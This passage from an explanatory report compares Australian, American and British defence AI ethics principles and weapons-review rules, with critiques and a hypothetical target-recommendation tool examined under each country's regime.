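The ICRC has a closer connection to the method, since it took part in the workshop. Devitt and colleagues cite its argument that a human-centred approach helps to keep people responsible for what AI decides. Devitt and Copeland also mention a post on the ICRC's blog that described the method as a way to involve industry early and reduce harm to civilians. Copeland was one of the post's two authors, so it is not an independent assessment, and its publication on the blog does not mean the ICRC endorsed it.

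### Criticism of the 2026 Policy Settings

Like the method, the Policy Settings require no minimum level of human control. They leave the choice of control model to the Accountable Officer, and the department's examples range from direct human oversight to "Machine-Machine-Teaming". Under the settings, an official is accountable for an attack even if no person decided on that particular attack.

The Conversation's writer welcomes the commitment to Article 36 reviews but finds the policy "more like a statement of intent". The writer objects that it gives no detail on how the Army, Navy and Air Force will carry out its requirements or how Defence will test AI that may behave unpredictably in combat, and little on monitoring, resources and reporting. The article appeared within about a week of the policy's release, when it was normal for guidance to be missing. The complaint is stronger now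 because months have passed with no public sign of that guidance.

Turillazzi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, is more worried about speed. Australia is paying for systems that shorten the time between detection and response, such as a joint air battle management system budgeted at up to A$3.15 billion. In a crisis over Taiwan, faster alerts could push leaders to decide before they understand what is happening, while operators under pressure approve whatever the software recommends.

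Turillazzi proposes a "slow mode" for crises, in which the software would require stronger evidence and have to display its uncertainty. Defence would also record the model version and assumptions behind important outputs, and Australia would publish a list of what it will not automate. Neither the method nor the settings includes such a list.

The legal part of the argument is weaker. In both the brief and a follow-up article in The Strategist, *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026), Turillazzi treats Article 36 as requiring informed human judgement in targeting, but it is a duty to review weapons. The brief also cites Devitt and Copeland for a governance framework that they themselves say Australia had not adopted. Neither piece discusses the Policy Settings by name, so it is hard to tell which gaps Turillazzi thinks the settings leave.

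The article on The Cove describes a scenario in which an ally's software recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. The author finds that published Australian doctrine does not specify whether the commander should apply the ally's standard for human judgement or Australia's. The author believes that commanders in practice follow whatever standard the ally has built into the tool. Unpublished orders may be more specific, and the author acknowledges that Defence is reviewing its doctrine.

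Some of the author's proposals are practical. Defence would publish a table of procedures that vary with the stage of targeting, the time available and the role of the AI. Riskier strikes would need a second officer's approval. A supplier's update to a model could trigger a new Article 36 review, because an update can change how a system behaves after lawyers have approved it. The Policy Settings do not name updates as a trigger. The author declines to recommend "meaningful human control" as a separate doctrine, preferring procedures that fit the way Australia works with its allies.

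The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026) argues the opposite, that the settings demand too much. EW is electromagnetic warfare, which includes finding and jamming an enemy's radio signals. "Cognitive" EW systems learn from each signal they detect, so their behaviour can change by the hour. The author considers the settings' traceability requirement "unachievable in practice" for a system that learns in the field, and expects officials who are personally accountable to avoid using one. A jammer that cuts a drone's radio link has a reversible effect, but is subject to the same rule as a weapon that kills. The author would rather judge officials on how well they tested and supervised the system.

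The author's company works on cognitive electronic warfare and so has an interest in looser rules. The argument also relies on a strict reading of "traceable". If it meant following a signal through every parameter of a neural network, no large model could pass. But the settings explicitly cover frontier models, so Defence presumably meant something more modest, such as records that let an investigator reconstruct what a system received and did. Still, the settings do not define the word, and a cautious official might well choose the strict reading.

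The method is less strict on this point. Devitt and colleagues accept that some AI decisions may remain opaque, and they set no required level of explanation. An EW developer would probably welcome that freedom, but Blanchard and colleagues object to much the same looseness.

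## How does it compare with the American and British defence AI principles?

The United States gave its armed forces official AI principles in 2020, and Britain did so in 2022. Australia's Department of Defence published its own in March 2026.

| | The method | 2026 Policy Settings | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Advice from a research agency | Defence policy | Pentagon policy | Ministry of Defence policy, with compulsory steps |
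| Form | Questions | Five principles, plus lawfulness and proportionate controls | Five principles, and a separate directive on weapons | Five principles, and a directive on applying them |
| Tools | Checklist, risk matrix, LEAPP | Accountable Officers, documented handovers | Implementation pathway, training, weapons reviews | Responsible-AI officers, risk assessments, annual statements |
| Weapons | No specific limits | A suitable control model, early advice on Article 36 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Meaningful human control" |

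### The American principles and weapons directive

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), in *Responsible AI*, describes the US military as the first in the world to adopt ethical principles for AI. The Secretary of Defense signed them on 21 February 2020, and the US Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed them the following year:

- **Responsible:** staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
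- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- **Reliable:** each capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing within those uses continues throughout its life.
- **Governable:** engineers make it possible to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to switch off a system that misbehaves.

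The 2021 memorandum also ordered a working council to produce an implementation pathway with specific actions, measures and timelines. The final version was due within 150 days, in October 2021, but the pathway is dated June 2022. The council also had to recommend how to build responsible AI into acquisition requirements, and Devitt and Copeland wanted Defence to do much the same in Australia. In mid-2021, by contrast, Australian project teams had a workshop report that they did not have to follow.

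The Pentagon covers weapons in a separate, older rule, Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles that weapons programs must follow, a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to oversee the process. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that still lacks a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

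A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the department was serious about having a process, but said the directive did not adequately address the ethical, legal and accountability problems of autonomous weapons. Similar complaints apply to the method, but unlike the method, the directive requires American program offices to complete certain reviews.

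### Does the law facet have an American equivalent?

In Appendix A of the method, Devitt and colleagues compare their facets with the American principles and four other frameworks. They match responsibility, governance and traceability with American principles that have almost the same names, and trust with both "equitable" and "reliable". For the law facet, they write "No equivalent" in every column.

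The American column quotes a 2019 draft by the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, rather than the text that the Pentagon adopted about four months later, which differs in some important ways. The draft made people responsible for the "outcomes" of AI as well as its use, but the adopted version drops that word. (Australia's 2026 Policy Settings do cover outcomes.) The draft also called for a way to shut down systems that show "unintended escalatory or other behaviour", while the adopted version mentions only "unintended behavior".

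None of the five American principles is about law, but the United States does have legal rules for military AI. A reader could easily take "No equivalent" to mean that it has none. When the Department of Defense announced the principles in 2020, it said they would build on an existing framework that included the Constitution, the law of war, treaties, and Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces. The principles were for new problems that the framework did not settle. The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not bind it, but Pentagon policy separately requires lawyers to review new weapons.

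The finding is also doubtful because de-escalation is one of the law facet's two topics, and the draft principle quoted in the appendix mentions escalation. Devitt and colleagues put that principle beside governance, so the law row understates the overlap. The other topic, using AI to recognise protected symbols and surrender, does seem to have no counterpart among the American principles.

### What the January 2026 strategy changed

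On 9 January 2026, the US Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" force. The strategy required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The department also had to use models without supplier restrictions "that may limit lawful military applications". For example, a company could no longer sell the Pentagon a model on condition that nobody used it to choose targets, if that use was lawful.

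Other parts of the strategy are about speed. The Pentagon wants to deploy the newest models within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that are not in statute, and the strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers". Under the strategy, staff should treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". The tone is markedly different from that of the 2021 memorandum, which presented testing and training as ways to earn the trust of the people who would use AI in war.

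Defense One (2026) reported that "responsible AI" and ethical considerations were among the blockers. That goes a little beyond the strategy's text. The list of blockers does not name ethics, although it ends with a catch-all for other policies that slow experimentation and fielding, which an official could probably apply to an ethics review. The section on responsible AI is separate. It is subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" and is about ideological "tuning" of models and suppliers' restrictions.

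The strategy does not mention or cancel the 2020 principles. A 2025 Department of Defense instruction on public affairs still cited the memorandum that adopted them, but the January strategy then required the CDAO to align all existing AI guidance with the strategy's directions.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, rescinded a Biden-era memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. The 2020 principles predate that memorandum, so the rescission does not appear to cover them. NSPM-11 keeps some of their content, since it requires AI to be reliable and controllable and holds commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. It has no clear counterpart to "traceable", and its rule against bias concerns "ideological bias", whereas the 2020 principle covered unintended bias of any kind.

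The principles seem to remain in force, because no public document revokes them. But they are department policy, and the same leadership has asked officials to revise or waive policies that get in the way. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, would require AI weapons to be consistent with the principles and the implementation pathway "as in effect on January 1, 2025". Fixing that date would stop the Pentagon from weakening the requirement by rewriting either document.

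The weapons directive is also due to change, because NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered a review every year after that. Just Security described the update as pending in July, and no revised version is publicly known. The Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would require weapons to allow human supervision and intervention, and to keep records of how they select targets. It would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The bill will not bind the Pentagon unless Congress enacts it.

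### The British principles and JSP 936

Britain published its five principles on 15 June 2022, alongside its Defence AI Strategy. They are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), by the government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, describes how the unit developed them with the Ministry of Defence.

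The Ministry of Defence issued its detailed rules in November 2024 as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The directive applies to every Defence project that includes AI, whether for the battlefield or the office. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended practice. The method's draft LEAPP used "shall" in a similar way.

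JSP 936 is less strict in practice than its wording suggests. A cover note calls it an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. The ministry gave staff early versions of several tools, including a framework for managing ethical risks, sets of assurance questions and a template for a "model card", a short document describing an AI model. Some of these serve much the same purpose as the method's checklist and risk matrix, but they help British teams meet mandatory requirements.

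The ministry declines to list acceptable and unacceptable weapon systems, because it thinks compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. It accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver ethically, but thinks it much more likely that a team could make a given concept acceptable. Its main test is "meaningful human control", which people exercise through "context-appropriate human involvement". Campaigners for a treaty often use the first phrase, but the second leaves the ministry a good deal of discretion.

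### Which principles do the Australian ones resemble?

The American column in the next table follows Appendix A, and the other two extend the comparison to the British and Australian principles.

| The method's facets | American principles | British principles | 2026 Policy Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Responsible | Responsibility | Accountable |
| Governance | Governable | No separate principle | No separate principle, but a requirement for proportionate controls |
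| Trust | Equitable; reliable | Bias and harm mitigation; reliability | Bias and harm mitigation; reliable and secure |
| Law | Separate rules | Separate rules | Separate requirement of lawfulness |
| Traceability | Traceable | Understanding | Explainable |
| No separate facet | No separate principle | Human-centricity | Human-centric |

Each of the settings' five principles corresponds to one of the five British principles. "Bias and harm mitigation" has the same name in both, and "human-centric" has nearly the same name. The settings' principles match the method's facets less closely. Human impact and bias each have their own principle in the settings, but the method spreads them across its topics and tools. Law is a facet in the method, while the settings make it a requirement separate from the principles.

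Australia's 2019 civilian framework, which Defence names as a source, explains only part of this. It includes human-centred values, reliability and accountability, but no principle called "bias and harm mitigation". Defence had told a parliamentary committee that it was drawing on British and American policies, so it quite likely borrowed from Britain.

Some of the wording looks American, though. The Australian Department of Defence asks staff to exercise "informed judgement and care", while the Pentagon asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Both also want AI to be reliable within "well-defined" uses. The method's facets are also closer to the American principles than to the British ones, which did not exist when Devitt and colleagues wrote.

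### A tool that recommends targets

Suppose an army wants software that analyses drone footage, picks out likely rocket launchers and ranks them for a commander, who must approve each strike. Because a person selects every target, the software is not an autonomous weapon system, but a bad recommendation could still lead to civilian deaths.

In Australia, an Accountable Officer would have to document and accept the tool's risks and limits, such as a tendency to mistake lorries for launchers. The officer would also choose a control model, probably direct human oversight, and make sure users were suitably trained. If the tool is part of a weapon system, staff must also seek early legal advice on an Article 36 review. The settings do not define a weapon system, so someone would first have to decide whether software that only makes recommendations counts. Seeking legal advice anyway would be sensible,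 because Article 36 covers means and methods of warfare as well as weapons.

The team could also use the method, although it is not required to. Under the method's confidence topic, the team would ask whether the training data included civilian vehicles that look like launchers.

The 2020 US principles would call for auditable data sources, testing within a defined use and a way to switch the tool off. It is less clear how far the weapons directive would apply. Software built into a weapon could count as part of a "semi-autonomous" system, in which a person selects the targets, but the tool might instead run on a separate computer at headquarters. *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software-driven chain from detection to strike as a weapon system itself, and says this would require a new definition. Schiff's bill expressly covers weapon systems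 that use AI to recommend or prioritise targets, and would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement.

Under the January strategy, the same tool's supplier could not forbid lawful targeting, and the Pentagon would want to install each new model within a month of release. Every new model can make different mistakes, so the "reliable" principle would mean little unless testers worked very quickly.

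In Britain, the team would have to follow JSP 936, and the army's responsible-AI officer would need processes to address each of the five principles. The team would also have to show that the commander had meaningful human control. Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, so the duty to review new weapons, means and methods applies there too.

If the tool produces 40 recommendations an hour, a commander has 90 seconds for each target and may do little more than click "approve". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics warned about this kind of problem at a Washington hearing in September 2026. An objector would have the best argument under the British standard, because clicking is hard to call meaningful control. But none of the three countries' published principles sets a minimum time for checking a target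 or a maximum number of targets per hour. The commander would be accountable in all three countries, however little time there was.

### Evidence that anyone follows the rules

Britain has published the most about how its rules are working. The Ministry of Defence's progress report *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025) lists 17 organisations with a Responsible AI Senior Officer, including the army, navy and air force. These officers set up governance, oversee training and submit annual statements backed by evidence that auditors can check. They do not build, test or certify AI systems. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, but the ministry described implementation overall as "at a formative stage".

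The report finds that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, which is a fairly generous conclusion to draw from the officers' statements about their own organisations. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026), an outside study, examines the practical difficulties of applying JSP 936 by reviewing its requirements. This method can show which rules are hard to carry out, but not how many teams comply.

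In the United States, the January strategy requires officials to measure how fast they deploy AI, how much staff use it and how it affects missions, but not whether they comply with the 2020 principles. The Senate committee's draft would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that AI weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association reports that this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

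Australia has published no comparable progress report on the 2026 Policy Settings, which are less than a year old. The settings list the Auditor-General among the outside bodies that scrutinise Defence, and an audit of even a few AI projects would show whether each had an Accountable Officer and a documented handover.
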